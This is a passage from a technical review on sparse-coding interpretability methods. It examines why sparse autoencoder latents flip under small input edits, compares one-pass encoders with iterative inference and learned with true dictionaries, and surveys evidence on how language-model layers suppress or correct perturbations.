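Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, compared the locally competitive algorithm with one-pass networks on natural images. For a ReLU unit, each set of inputs that produces the same response is flat, because a change perpendicular to the unit's weights has no effect. For sparse coding units, these sets curved away from the origin in nearly every relevant direction they tested. This means that a unit responds less as the image moves away from its preferred pattern. They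 sampled 100 units at each dictionary size, using 54 million images per size, and found more curvature with larger dictionaries.

Paiton and colleagues argue that this selectivity forces an attacker to make changes that resemble meaningful image structure. They also report that the sparse coding networks were more robust to attacks than the one-pass networks. This is evidence for iterative inference, and the comparison is unusually clean because the networks take pixels as input, with no language model in between.

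However, selectivity can also cause flips. In the two-atom example, the edit is almost perpendicular to both atoms, yet it changes each L1 latent by 0.14, about 100 times as much as it changes each ReLU score. This stronger response is correct if the movement reflects a different feature, but it makes the latents less steady if the movement comes from a trivial change of wording.

*LCANets++* (2023) builds the same algorithm into several layers of an audio classifier and reports fewer classification errors on perturbed and attacked inputs. It too measures the classifier's output, which could stay the same even if individual latents changed.

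### When iterative inference should reduce flips

Exact inference should help most when the flips come from changes in other active features whose atoms are clearly distinct. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the one-pass encoder wrongly turned off latent 2 when feature 1 grew stronger. The two active atoms have a $\sigma_{\min}$ of 0.71, so the exact code moves at most 1.4 times as far as the activation while the same latents stay on. Latent 2 has a value of 0.4 in that code, far enough from zero that small disturbances won't turn it off.

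Flips are more likely when several atoms are almost interchangeable. A large dictionary might have separate latents for closely related kinds of dog, and a slight edit to the context could make one fit better than another. A limit on the number of active latents then makes the code jump between them. L1 inference changes the code more gradually, but a small change in the input can still push a latent to zero. In matching pursuit, a near-tie in an early round can also change every later choice.

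Exact inference could make weak latents steadier or less steady. It can recover a weak feature that interference had hidden, but the recovered latent may have a value just above zero and flip easily.

We could predict which case applies to a given activation from the smallest singular value of its active atoms, its encoder gap, its weakest active value and how far ordinary edits move the activation. If most flips are swaps between near-duplicate atoms, counting each group of similar atoms as one latent would remove those swaps without changing the encoder.

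## Separating encoder errors from dictionary errors

When a code is wrong, the encoder, the dictionary or both may be at fault. The most direct test is an encoder swap, in which researchers keep a trained autoencoder's dictionary, replace its encoder with an iterative method, and see what improves. Published results on whether this helps seem to conflict, largely because the studies measured different things and used dictionaries of different quality.

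### What a null result shows

If both the encoder and the dictionary are faulty, fixing only one may not help. The table gives invented scores for how well a code recovers the true features.

| | Learned dictionary | True dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Iterative inference | 0.30 | 0.95 |

With the learned dictionary, replacing the one-pass encoder with better inference doesn't raise the score here. But the one-pass encoder would lower the score by 0.35 if the dictionary were the true one. The null result only means that better inference can't help until someone improves the dictionary.

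A swap can also fail for reasons unrelated to the dictionary. The iterative method may have a badly chosen sparsity penalty, or the activation may not contain enough information to determine the code. Even if the swap improves a score, that score may not depend on whether the right latents are on.

### Withheld feature combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the swap on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. In the main experiments, up to ten features were active at once, with strengths between 0 and 1. A random matrix compressed the features into fewer dimensions, in one setting from 100 to 47.

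They also withheld some combinations of features from training. With 100 features, feature 1 occurred in the training data only alongside features 2 to 50, and the test inputs combined it with features 51 to 100. An encoder can learn to count features 2 to 50 as evidence for feature 1, which works in training and fails on the new combinations. Iterative inference with the true dictionary uses no training data, so it cannot learn this shortcut. This matters for flips because an odd edit can also produce a combination that was rare in training.

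The main score is the average matched correlation that O'Neill and colleagues used. The comparison includes DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by alternating between running FISTA and updating the atoms.

| Dictionary | Inference | Correlation with true features |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95, falling to about 0.3 with 10,000 features |
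| Autoencoder's | Its own encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Autoencoder's | FISTA, starting from zero | 0.15–0.4 |
| Autoencoder's | FISTA, starting from the encoder's code | 0.15–0.4 |

With the true dictionary, FISTA reached a correlation of at least 0.83 at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, even on the withheld combinations, so the activations contained the information needed. With the autoencoder's dictionary, FISTA did about as badly as the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor.

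The last row adds little independent evidence. FISTA minimises a convex objective, so after enough rounds it reaches the same code from any starting point, and 100 rounds were enough here. Starting from the encoder's code made a modest difference only for TopK with ten or fewer rounds of FISTA.

The dictionaries themselves support this conclusion. Their atoms had about the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, and rescaling them changed nothing. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between learned atoms and their matching true directions was only about 0.2–0.35, too low for any inference method to recover the features. This similarity may be no better than chance. If the number of dimensions followed the same formula as in the 100-feature setting, there were about 124, and a true direction's best match among 5,000 random atoms would have a similarity of about 0.3.

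### How far the null result reaches

The swap did help somewhat with a better penalty. The main comparison used $\lambda = 0.1$ for FISTA, but when Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 2, about 0.5 worked best. With that penalty and 5,000 features, the correlation for ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries rose from roughly 0.25 to 0.4, compared with 0.95 for the true dictionary. So the swap closed about a fifth of the gap, and the dictionary accounted for the rest.

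TopK is a bigger exception. With 100 features, its atoms had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true directions, and FISTA on this dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on the withheld combinations. Elsewhere in the study, the TopK autoencoder's own codes reached only about 0.35–0.45 at the same size, and only about half of the latents its encoder turned on were correct. The two correlations come from different test sets, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but replacing the encoder with FISTA seems to have helped a great deal in the one case where the dictionary was good. Five rounds of further dictionary learning raised the correlation only from 0.87 to 0.94.

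The way the autoencoders were trained may also partly explain the poor dictionaries. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders turned on about 90% of their latents, although only a tenth of the features were present. Training had hardly enforced sparsity, so it did little to make the atoms match individual features. The test of different penalties varied the penalty in FISTA but not the one used in training. Autoencoders for language models are usually far sparser, so their dictionaries may be better than these.

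Every method's failure to learn large dictionaries could also partly reflect too little data. The experiments with 5,000 features used 5,000 training samples, so with ten features active at a time, each feature appeared only about ten times. In the 100-feature setting, features appear that rarely when there are 100 samples, and DL-FISTA's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. But the autoencoders' correlations stayed low in that setting even with 100,000 samples, levelling off at 0.35–0.45 for ReLU and TopK and falling below 0.1 for JumpReLU.

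### Why an appendix blames the encoder

In an appendix, Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that "the amortised encoder remains the bottleneck", which contradicts their main conclusion. They base this statement on an experiment in which they varied the number of dimensions. FISTA's correlation jumped to nearly 1 once there were enough dimensions for sparse recovery, while the autoencoders' correlations stayed at 0.2–0.5.

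This experiment compares each autoencoder with FISTA on a different dictionary, either the true one or the one learned by DL-FISTA. Because the dictionary and the inference change together, we can't tell which of them limited the autoencoders. The swap changes only the inference. Its results fit the main conclusion better for ReLU and JumpReLU, and for all the autoencoders at 5,000 features, but they fit the appendix's reading better for TopK with 100 features.

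A small experiment with three features in two dimensions shows that a more powerful encoder doesn't always find the right latents. The training data combined feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Adding an encoder layer with 256 units made the codes nearly perfect on the trained pairs. When features 1 and 3 appeared together, the encoder returned codes for the trained pairs, so the latents were wrong on every such input.

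### The test on Gemma 2 2B

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes instead. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, the classifiers' average accuracy over eight text datasets was 95.79% with DL-FISTA codes, 94.63% with a TopK autoencoder's codes, and 95.62% with the raw activations. DL-FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points.

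This is evidence that per-input inference is practical at this scale, but it isn't an encoder swap, because DL-FISTA learned its own dictionary. The improvement could come from the atoms, the inference or both. The datasets also contained no withheld combinations. On the much smaller Pythia 70M, DL-FISTA averaged 92.38% and both alternatives averaged 92.21%, a negligible difference.

### Swaps on Qwen and Llama

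*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports a true swap on larger language models, with a more favourable result. The expander design saves storage by giving each atom only a few non-zero entries, at positions fixed before training. The smallest version has 7 non-zero entries per atom, out of 2,048. The encoder multiplies its input by the transposed dictionary, adds a bias, and applies TopK.

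The swap replaced this encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit and kept the number of active latents at 64. The score measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. It is 1 if the predictions are as good as with the original activation and 0 if they are as bad as with a vector of zeros. The table has the results for layer 12 of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B.

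| Dictionary | Qwen, encoder | Qwen, matching pursuit | Llama, encoder | Llama, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 entries per atom | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 30 entries per atom | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| 102 entries per atom | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Dense atoms, 240 latents | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Dense atoms, 816 latents | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

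Mendoza-Smith concludes that, on large models, the encoder accounts for most of the gap between the expander with 30 entries per atom and the dense autoencoder with 240 latents, which has the same number of learned decoder values. Using matching pursuit for both shrank the gap on Llama from 0.060 to 0.007. On Qwen, the expander went from 0.012 behind to 0.005 ahead. With 102 entries per atom, most of the gap to the matching dense autoencoder remained.

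A full dense autoencoder, which has 16,384 latents like the expanders, is a more demanding comparison. With its own encoder, it scored 0.983 on Qwen and 0.958 on Llama. The swap closed between a fifth and a half of the gap between each expander's score and the dense autoencoder's. The restricted atoms presumably explain most of the remaining gap.

The expander's encoder also has to use the transposed dictionary, so unlike most encoders, it can't learn separate rows that cancel interference between overlapping atoms. The dense autoencoders do have separate rows, and the two small ones gained at most 0.007 from the swap. But they also have fewer latents than dimensions, which makes one-pass encoding easier. So these results don't show how much a standard large autoencoder for Qwen or Llama would gain.

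In one test on Pythia 70M, with a standard dense autoencoder of 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, matching pursuit cut the reconstruction error from 34.3% to 27.0% of the activation's length. This agrees with earlier work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Mendoza-Smith credits the team with first applying gradient pursuit to frozen dense dictionaries, in 2024, and cites its work as evidence that better inference improves reconstruction. However, even an optimised version of matching pursuit was about 11,000 times slower on the dense dictionary than the encoder was on the same graphics card.

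### Better reconstruction with the wrong latents

Barin-Pacela and colleagues evaluated their swap by whether the code matched the true features. Mendoza-Smith couldn't check this in language models, and instead measured the reconstruction and its effect on the model's predictions.

Orthogonal matching pursuit should nearly always improve reconstruction, because it picks atoms and refits their coefficients to reduce the remaining error, even if no atom in the dictionary matches a feature. Replacing the encoder with it can therefore improve the reconstruction and the model's predictions without activating more of the right latents.

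Part of the gain may not involve the choice of latents at all, since refitting only changes their values. Mendoza-Smith gives results that let us estimate how large this part is, for the expander with 7 entries per atom on Pythia 70M:

- The encoder had a reconstruction error of 57.0% of the activation's length.
- Choosing all 64 atoms at once and refitting their values gave 54.6%. These atoms were mostly the encoder's own choices, with an overlap of about 82%.
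- Choosing the atoms one at a time gave 45.8%.

About four-fifths of the improvement came from choosing the atoms one at a time. The swap must have changed which latents were on, so it could change which ones flip. But we can't tell from these results whether the new choices were more often correct.

The difference in measures explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. The studies also used different dictionaries, and FISTA with a fixed penalty can behave differently from a method with a fixed number of latents. A simple way to separate these explanations would be to run one swap on synthetic data and report both reconstruction and recovery.

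### When better inference helps

Nelson and colleagues found a third kind of outcome. They trained each autoencoder several times on the same data, matched the latents across runs, and measured how often the runs turned on the same latents for the same input. They measured this first with the autoencoders' own encoders, then with orthogonal matching pursuit on the learned dictionaries.

The synthetic data had 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. The real activations came from Pythia 160M and the image model DINOv2. The TopK and AbsTopK autoencoders had 40 active latents. AbsTopK keeps the scores with the largest absolute values, so its latents can be negative. In the table, agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

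| Data and autoencoder | Similarity of dictionaries | Agreement, own encoder | Agreement, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Synthetic, AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 160M, TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Pythia 160M, AbsTopK | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The synthetic rows fit the TopK exception above. Swapping in better inference hardly mattered when the learned dictionaries were poor. When the dictionaries nearly agreed across runs, which suggests that they were close to the truth, the swap almost doubled the agreement, so the encoder was the main problem in that case.

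On real activations, replacing the encoder with matching pursuit made agreement worse in every case. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned atoms aren't distinct enough, since matching pursuit should do at least as well as the encoder when the atoms are distinct. A more powerful encoder also lowered agreement. On Pythia, a five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction in the study, but agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

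These figures concern changes between training runs, so they bear on flips only indirectly. There is a mathematical connection, though. Suppose $h = Dz$, and a second run learns the dictionary $D' = D + E$. Then

$$h = D'z - Ez$$

With the second dictionary, an inference method has to recover the same code $z$ under a disturbance of $-Ez$. A method that changes latents in response to this disturbance may also change them when an edit moves the activation by a similar amount. The disturbance is probably larger than the change a typical synonym causes, because a similarity of 0.81 between matched atoms corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a swap on a real dictionary would make latents steadier.

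### Flips that no inference method can repair

A wrong dictionary can make a flip unavoidable. In the earlier example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, removing feature 2 turned a blended latent off and latent 1 on, although feature 1 was present throughout. The atoms of these two latents are linearly independent, so each activation has only one code that reconstructs it exactly. Any method that reconstructs both activations exactly will therefore produce this flip.

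A dictionary can also contain the right atoms and still leave the code undetermined. Nelson and colleagues prove that the codes can differ even when the data determine the dictionary's atoms, apart from their order and signs. They construct a dictionary for which any continuous encoder has an alternative that is equally sparse and reconstructs equally well, but turns on different latents for some inputs. This is an extreme case because all the atoms lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active latents. But a learned dictionary could have the same problem within a small group of atoms.

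A version of their construction with four atoms in a plane shows how this leads to flips:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (0,\ 1), \quad d_3 = (0.89,\ 0.45), \quad d_4 = (0.45,\ 0.89)$$

Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, so $h = (1, 1)$. The correct code is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, but $(0, 0, 0.75, 0.75)$ also reconstructs the activation with two active latents. An edit then weakens feature 2 to 0.4, so $h = (1, 0.4)$. Both features are still present, so no latent should flip.

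With a very small penalty, exact L1 inference gives $(0, 0, 0.75, 0.75)$ before the edit and $(0.2, 0, 0.89, 0)$ after it. Latent 1 turns on and latent 4 turns off. The reconstruction is essentially perfect both times, and there is no amortization gap. A method that always preferred atoms 1 and 2 would avoid the flip here, but it would turn on the wrong latents if the model also had features 3 and 4 and the same activation came from them.

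Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly identifiable. The reconstruction error has to be low on almost every input, features have to occur in varied combinations and strengths, and the atoms used by any two inputs have to be distinct when taken together. This last condition is a form of restricted isometry that covers only the combinations that occur in the data, which makes it possible to check. For a set $S$ of atoms of length one, their measure of overlap is equivalent to

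$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i, j \in S \\ i \neq j}} (d_i^\top d_j)^2$$

They computed it for the 80 atoms with the largest scores on each input. The AbsTopK dictionary for Pythia had a value of 0.18, compared with about 0.10 for random atoms in 768 dimensions, so atoms that score highly on the same input overlapped considerably more than random ones.

Adding this measure to the training objective lowered it to 0.11. Agreement under matching pursuit rose from 0.40 to 0.47, even though the dictionaries agreed slightly less across runs. This is good evidence that overlap between competing atoms makes exact inference unstable. But the synthetic dictionaries had about the same overlap and an agreement of 0.91, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. Real activations may not be exact sums of 40 features, and the autoencoders' reconstruction error on Pythia was still 15–18% of the squared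 length of the activation, far above the low error that the theorem requires.

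## Tracing a single flip to its cause

An encoder swap compares averages over many latents and inputs. To explain a single flip, we have to ask whether it would still have happened if one thing had changed. Researchers can often test this directly in a toy network, but not in a language model, whose true features they don't know. It is also unclear whether a latent should match the best sparse code or whatever the model's later layers respond to.

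### Four counterfactual claims

Suppose an edit flips latent $j$, which stands for feature $j$. Each candidate cause makes a claim about what would have prevented the flip:

1. Real change: the latent would have kept its state if feature $j$ had kept its value.
2. Interference: it would have kept its state if the other features' contributions to its score had stayed the same.
3. Encoder error: it would have kept its state if a more exact method had computed both codes with the same dictionary.
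4. Wrong dictionary: it would have kept its state if the atoms had been the true feature directions, with an encoder of the same type fitted to them.

The third claim has to name the method, because FISTA and matching pursuit can turn on different latents for the same activation.

More than one claim can be true of the same flip. Suppose a latent's score is 0.08 above its cutoff. An edit weakens the feature, which lowers the score by 0.05, and changes the interference, which lowers it by another 0.05. Undoing either change would have kept the latent on, so the first two claims are both true. If each change had lowered the score by 0.10, undoing just one wouldn't have prevented the flip, because the other would still have turned the latent off. Both claims would then be false, even though the two changes together caused the flip.

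### Evidence for each claim

A shift in later layers' activations is evidence that the feature itself changed. If the feature appeared, those activations should shift as they do on other texts with that feature. But an edit usually changes several features, and all of them affect later layers. Putting "mycelium" into a headline will change the model's predictions whether or not the flipped latent's own feature changed.

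The best clue to interference is the direction in which the activation moved. If the movement lines up better with other atoms than with the flipped latent's atom, another feature probably moved the score. In the earlier three-atom example, the edit moved the activation exactly along atom 3, but latent 2 flipped. This clue can mislead when features form a hierarchy. For example, adding the word "poodle" may move the activation along a poodle atom and switch on a dog latent because the two latents' atoms overlap. This looks like interference even though the text now mentions a dog.

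If the flip disappears when an iterative method encodes both activations with the same dictionary, an encoder error is the likely cause. However, the iterative method may have been wrong both times. For example, a large enough sparsity penalty keeps every latent off, so no flips remain.

A flip that disappears with a second dictionary suggests a fault in the first, although the second may have no latent for the feature. Paulo and Belrose's training runs shared only 30% of their latents. If the flip persists, the first dictionary may still be at fault, because training can produce the same fault in both. Absorption, for example, makes codes sparser, so training for sparsity can produce it in both dictionaries.

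### An invented example with 100 flips

In a toy network, we can vary the inference method and the dictionary separately. Suppose edits cause 100 flips in an autoencoder that has a learned dictionary and a one-pass encoder with fixed cutoffs. We then encode the same pairs of activations in three other ways. The table gives invented numbers for how many of the original 100 flips remain.

| | Learned dictionary | True dictionary |
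|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 100 | 55 |
| Iterative inference | 60 | 20 |

Better inference alone removes 40 flips, the true dictionary alone removes 45, and the two together remove 80. To see how the faults combine, we have to follow each flip through all four pairings of inference method and dictionary.

| Number of flips | Better inference prevents it | True dictionary prevents it | Both together prevent it |
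|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | yes | yes | yes |
| 15 | yes | no | yes |
| 20 | no | yes | yes |
| 20 | no | no | yes |
| 20 | no | no | no |

By the definitions above, encoder error caused 40 flips and the wrong dictionary caused 45. Both counts include the same 25 flips, because fixing either fault would have prevented them. They leave out another 20 because either fault alone was enough to produce those flips.

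Suppose that feature $j$ really appeared or disappeared in 15 of the flips that always remain. In the other 85 flips, feature $j$ kept its value, so its contribution to the score didn't change. If the activation contains nothing besides features, only interference can have moved the score across the cutoff in those flips. Interference therefore caused 85 flips and real changes caused 15. Adding the 40 encoder errors and 45 dictionary errors gives 185 causes for 100 flips.

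The total exceeds 100 because interference often introduces an error that the encoder then fails to remove, so the same flip counts under both causes. It therefore makes little sense to divide these flips between interference and encoder error. In five of the 85, however, interference leaves too little information in the activation for any method to recover the code, so there is no encoder error.

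The totals in the first table don't determine the second. Even if fixing both faults prevents every flip that fixing one would, the number of flips that either fix alone would prevent could be anywhere from 5 to 40. Studies would therefore have to report results for each flip.

We can make the shares for the two faults add up by averaging each fix's effect over both orders of applying them, a method called the Shapley value. Better inference removes 40 flips if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its share is 37.5. The dictionary's share is 42.5, and the sum is 80. But this is just a convention for dividing the credit, and it doesn't show how many flips need both fixes.

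Starting from observed flips also makes any replacement look good, because a latent near its cutoff may flip with one encoder and not with another that is equally accurate. As a control, researchers could train a second one-pass encoder for the same dictionary. If it removed 30 of the 100 flips, only about 10 of the 40 removed by the iterative method could be attributed to better inference. Researchers would also have to count new flips, since an iterative method that removes 40 flips and adds 50 makes the latents less steady.

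### When the model makes the encoder's mistake

In this example, a latent is correct if it matches the true features. Someone who wants to predict what the model will do may care more about the features the model acts on, which can differ from the true ones.

Later layers also read the activation through linear maps and nonlinearities. Leaving out normalisation, one unit in an MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) computes

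$$\phi(u^\top h + b)$$

where $u$ is its reading direction, $b$ is a bias and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. A latent in a one-pass encoder has the same form. If interference raises the latent's score, it also raises the input of any unit that reads along a similar direction. The unit may then respond as if the feature were present.

In that case, iterative inference would subtract the interference and leave the latent off. This would describe the text correctly, but it would hide the model's error of behaving as though the feature were there.

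This argument depends on the model's units reading along directions similar to the encoder's rows. They may not, because the encoder is trained to help reconstruct activations, while the model is trained to predict text. Training to predict text should discourage the units from reading along directions that let harmful interference through.

The model also has many more layers than the encoder. Each layer adds its output to the activation that the next layer reads, so a later layer can subtract part of what an earlier one added. Learned ISTA, whose layers carry out rounds of sparse coding, shows that stacked layers can remove interference that a single layer can't. But Stevinson and colleagues call it an open question whether ordinary networks reduce interference through nonlinear operations or make use of it.

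### Activation plateaus

One way to find the cause of a flip is to change an early activation slightly and measure what happens in later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, did this in GPT-2 small by rotating activations after the first layer in random directions, keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat stretch, called an activation plateau, did not appear when they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

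One proposed explanation is that a random perturbation adds a little noise to many features, and the model suppresses this noise as it would suppress interference. There could also be a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on unusual activations.

A plateau also means that if later layers don't react, this is only weak evidence that no feature changed. A 40-degree rotation leaves a cosine similarity of 0.77, the same as replacing 23 of the 100 equally strong features in the earlier example. The plateau may be narrower for replaced features than for a random change, but the loss of a single feature could easily fall within it.

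In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's output changes as its activation moves between two real ones. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, replaced the activation after the first layer with 50 evenly spaced points between the pair's two activations. In trained models, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, then jumped and stayed close to that of the second. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after longer training, while the output of untrained models changed almost linearly.

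Later layers therefore suppress small changes within a region and amplify them near its edge. Interference that pushed an activation across such an edge could have a large effect on the model. The results are less clear for edits like synonym swaps. In three hand-picked pairs of similar prompts, including two that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed nearly linearly. Janiak and colleagues scaled each curve by its total change, so its shape doesn't show how large the response was.

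*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that several layers work together to suppress small changes. In examples from GPT-2 Large, plateaus became flatter as the number of layers between the change and the measurement increased. Holding the MLP outputs fixed during the interpolation eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. So MLP neurons, which have the same form as one-pass latents, can suppress small changes when many layers of them act in sequence. But the experiment measured the overall change, so it doesn't show whether the layers removed interference or weak features that were really present.

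### Responses to feature directions

Later layers could separate interference from real features only if they responded more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several. Heimersheim and Mendel thought they had found something similar, because moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random one.

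Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a problem with this comparison. Moving towards another activation also subtracts part of the original one, and that subtraction alone has a large effect. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and artificial activations gave nearly the same result. They also found that perturbing activations along the atoms of inactive latents changed the predictions more than perturbing them along uniformly random directions, but the comparison with more realistic random directions depended on the autoencoder's type and sparsity.

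Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a stricter test. They model the later response to a perturbation $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|\hat f_i^\top v|^p\Big)$$

where $\hat f_i$ is a candidate feature direction, $w_i$ measures the model's sensitivity to it, and $F$ is some function of the sum. If $p = 2$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either one alone. If $p$ is greater than 2, the mixture has less effect.

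The experiments perturbed activations at layer 2, measured the response at the second-to-last layer, and estimated $p$ from the rotation needed to reach a set response. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B. Contrastive directions are average differences in activations between prompts that differ in one concept, and MELBO finds directions by maximising the response at the later layer.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
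|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models. This is good evidence that later layers respond differently to candidate feature directions than to mixtures of them, but the difference is small. If these layers are equally sensitive to $m$ directions, a perturbation spread evenly over them has to be $m^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as one along a single direction to produce the same response. With $p = 2.42$, this factor is 1.06 for two directions. If the formula also holds for larger mixtures, which the study didn't test, the factor is only about 1.5 for 100 directions.

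The true effect may be larger, because the candidate directions are probably inexact. In a toy model with known features, $p$ was 3–3.4 for the true directions and fell to 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider other explanations, such as the model pulling unusual activations back towards the usual ones without correcting individual features.

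### Corrections between layers

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied ordinary, unperturbed text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's addition to the activation tends to point partly against the previous layer's addition. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if both additions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Interventions showed that the cancellation depends on how strongly the previous layer contributed.

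Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing inappropriate ones. If they are right, a latent can flip because the model briefly represents a feature and then discards it. The flip would be a real change at that layer, even if it hardly affects the output. However, they found no such cancellation in GPT-2, so its activation plateaus must have another source.

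Corrections can also come too late to prevent an effect. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a concept's direction to the activations of one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence they had altered. Accuracy reached 88% when they added it at layer 2 and fell to chance (10%) beyond layer 8. They argue that the perturbation fades over later layers, so the model has to use it before it fades. The result shows that the model can act on an unusual change even if later layers weaken it, although the change here was a deliberately added concept, which is not the same as interference.

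The size of the change in a layer's activations is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) examined how typos, scanning errors and similar input changes affected five models. The layers whose activations changed most were often not the ones where restoring the original activation corrected the output. In some cases, the two measures were anti-correlated across layers. A test of whether the model reacts to a flip therefore has to change the activation and check the output.

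### A test on attacked texts

Li and colleagues published their code and data, so researchers could run an encoder swap on the attacked texts with the same dictionaries. If a flip disappeared under iterative inference, they could then test whether the model makes the encoder's mistake. Let $v_j$ be the latent's encoder row and $a_j' - a_j$ the change in its score. The smallest change to the attacked activation that restores the original score is

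$$\delta = -\frac{a_j' - a_j}{\|v_j\|_2^2}\,v_j$$

They would add $\delta$ to the activation, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs. For a latent that the attack switched on, they would check whether the output changes as it does when they remove the same feature from texts that contain it. If so, the model was probably responding to the interference as if it were the feature. If the output doesn't change, the model may be suppressing the interference, or it may not use the feature on that text.

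The comparison needs a control, because an artificial activation can cause a reaction just by being unusual. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, combined latents into artificial activations and ran 1,000 perturbations from each type of starting point. The plateaus around these activations were weaker than those around real ones, even when the latents had realistic frequencies and overlaps. The control for $\delta$ should be other changes of the same length, drawn from differences between real activations.
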